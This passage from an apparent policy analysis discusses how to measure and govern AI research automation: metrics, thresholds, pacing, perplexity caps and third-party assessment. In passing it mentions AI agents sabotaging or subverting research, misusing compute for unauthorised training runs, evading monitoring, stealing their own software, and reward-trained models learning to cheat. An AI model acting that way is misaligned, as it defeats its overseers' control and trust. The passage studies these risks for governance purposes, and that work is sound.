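| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Build the software and deal with privacy concerns |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Choose the decisions and design the survey |
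| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Define the actions and collect the rules from each team |

Companies already have most of the information for the first and last of these, since they keep accounts and have to decide what their agents can access. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published records don't seem to include any of the four. From the full list, developers mainly publish test results and occasional staff surveys.

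A bigger problem is that the fourteen metrics don't include a rule for when to act. If some rise and others fall, a company can emphasise whichever look reassuring. The metrics might also barely change when the last task that still needed people is automated, even though Amdahl's law implies that this could speed up progress enormously. Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. The metrics would therefore work better alongside a threshold than in place of one.

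### Thresholds based on practice

The *Bare Minimum Mitigations* paper presents two thresholds that 20 participants agreed on at a two-day workshop. A company reaches the first when it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This threshold depends on how much the company relies on agents in practice, so nobody has to judge whether a model could replace the whole staff.

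When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median answer was 40% of the team, below the 50% in this threshold. If output were proportional to the number of staff, the threshold would correspond to a twofold uplift. Anthropic would then have passed it by Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, but not by the lower estimates.

Clymer and colleagues want two safeguards in place by the time a company reaches this threshold. Its staff should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, both safeguards have to work even against agents that try to defeat them.

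The second threshold is met when AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about such risks, and should have security that can stop both well-resourced attackers and the AI systems themselves from taking the software.

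An outsider would find the thresholds harder to check than the safeguards. No company will lay off half its researchers as a test, so the first threshold depends on insiders' guesses about what would happen if it did. The second is a forecast about something that may never happen. But an assessor could test a safeguard directly by having an agent attempt an unauthorised training run in a controlled setting and checking whether the company noticed. One of the fourteen metrics is a test of this kind.

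Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so it would be unfair to expect the precision of a legal test. Their point was that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare. Less than two years later, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold.

### Pacing some kinds of research

A more recent proposal is to prepare to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to do this in a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement left open what "pacing" would involve.

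The following month, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that governments and companies first identify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power away from those activities. Those resources could instead go into serving customers, building applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

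The paper gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them. One would limit how fast successive models improve on benchmarks they haven't saturated. Others depend on a particular danger, such as an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or causing a certain amount of harm by acting against its developers' intentions. These dangers would be easier to recognise than a doubling of progress, but a threshold that required actual harm would give no early warning.

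Redirecting computing power does little good if it goes to something equally risky, and most of what OpenAI freed by restricting Astra went to other models. Fist and colleagues therefore put a lot of weight on verification, and describe four approaches:

- Meters in a data centre could record how much power it draws. Training a model tends to produce large, coordinated peaks, while running a finished one is usually steadier.
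- Secure parts built into the chips could confirm facts about the code they run.
- Inspectors could repeat a small random sample of a company's computations to check that they match what it declared, much as a tax office audits only some returns.
- A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

None of these is ready for use, and by the paper's estimate barely 50 people work on the technology. Automated research also poses a particular difficulty for power meters, because research agents are finished models and running them may look much the same as serving customers. This proposal would send some of the computing power to serving customers, so an inspector would need to know what the agents were doing, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

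Within one country, the threat of legal action could make up for some of this. A government could require records and punish a company that falsified them. An international agreement would be harder to enforce and might require large-scale inspections unless the technology improves.

### Limiting capability with perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. A limit on the finished model would apply whether people or AI agents had found the improvements, so nobody would need to work out how much of the research AI did.

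The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of text. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better.

Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, better prediction should reveal progress that a collection of separate tests might miss. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model had reached a limit.

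The proposal leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but a company could agree to this one today without changing anything.

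Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He called loss, which carries the same information as perplexity, an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more critical of using it as the basis for a limit and, according to oaoage's summary, had three objections.

First, perplexity does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Second, developers can change the perplexity figure by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. For example, a company close to the limit might leave some useful text out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more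 reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. His worry is reasonable, because a model trained to maximise a score can also learn to cheat.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. It covers reasoning models whose developers release the trained parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the best models were gaining 16 points a year, a cap would still allow gains of about eight. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the closed models of the leading companies. Those companies might improve their models faster than this under a cap, since they would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict.

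A limit on perplexity would account for gains from more efficient methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone. Applying the same limit to every company would require a shared test, since each company now measures loss on its own data.

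Kaplan would combine measures of models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of the danger than a perplexity limit alone, because a company could stay below that limit while its staff lost track of what its agents were doing. But the third measure requires estimating how much of the acceleration came from AI, a problem that a capability limit avoids.

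### Who should do the measuring?

So far, developers mostly measure themselves and choose what to publish. A company might overstate how much it has automated because impressive figures help it commercially, or understate it because it fears government intervention. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki went further in September 2026 and said that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

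Public figures let independent researchers find mistakes and dispute interpretations, as they did with METR's graph of Anthropic's progress. The usual argument against publishing, that it helps competitors, is strong for a new training method, which could speed up every rival, but weaker for the number of agents' sabotage attempts or the share of spending that goes on computing power. Some of the secrecy was evidently a choice. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though he admitted that they gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve twelve days later.

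Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish a great deal about research automation, including how often people intervene in agents' work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They think most leading developers in the United States and China probably know the general technical facts already. But they would keep these disclosures voluntary and legally require companies to publish only information about risk management, such as their safety frameworks and the documents describing how their models should behave. A company could comply fully with the law without revealing how much of its research was done by AI.

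Companies could share more in confidential reports to a government. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest such reports for AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the uses of computing power and the capital share. Governments could then publish industry averages. These would protect each company's secrets, but they could also hide what is happening at the company that matters most. If the share of computing power used by agents rises from 10% to 70% at one company and stays at 10% at two others of the same size, the average rises only to 30%.

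The US government tried something like this in January 2024, when it used emergency powers to collect information about frontier AI. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it. State laws are now in force, but Fist and colleagues note that neither California's nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. Two bills from the summer of 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

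Reports are only useful if officials can understand and question them. Fist and colleagues think the US government lacks the institutions for this. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, and they want the centre to place staff inside the companies. Even then, the public would have to trust officials who couldn't show their evidence.

Outside assessors could be a compromise, because they can examine secrets and publish a judgement. METR's work at Anthropic showed that this is possible, but also that a company can redact most of the best evidence. Assessors may also depend on companies in less visible ways. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, misses recent employment, past consulting and pending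 job offers, and that the Forum's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop an assessor from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

Stricter disclosure rules could deal with most of these conflicts, but not with the last one. As long as companies choose who gets access, an assessor who criticizes them risks losing that access. A law could let a regulator choose the assessor and guarantee the assessor access to the evidence. Companies could still keep their methods from competitors, but they would no longer decide alone which evidence is too sensitive for anyone else to check.
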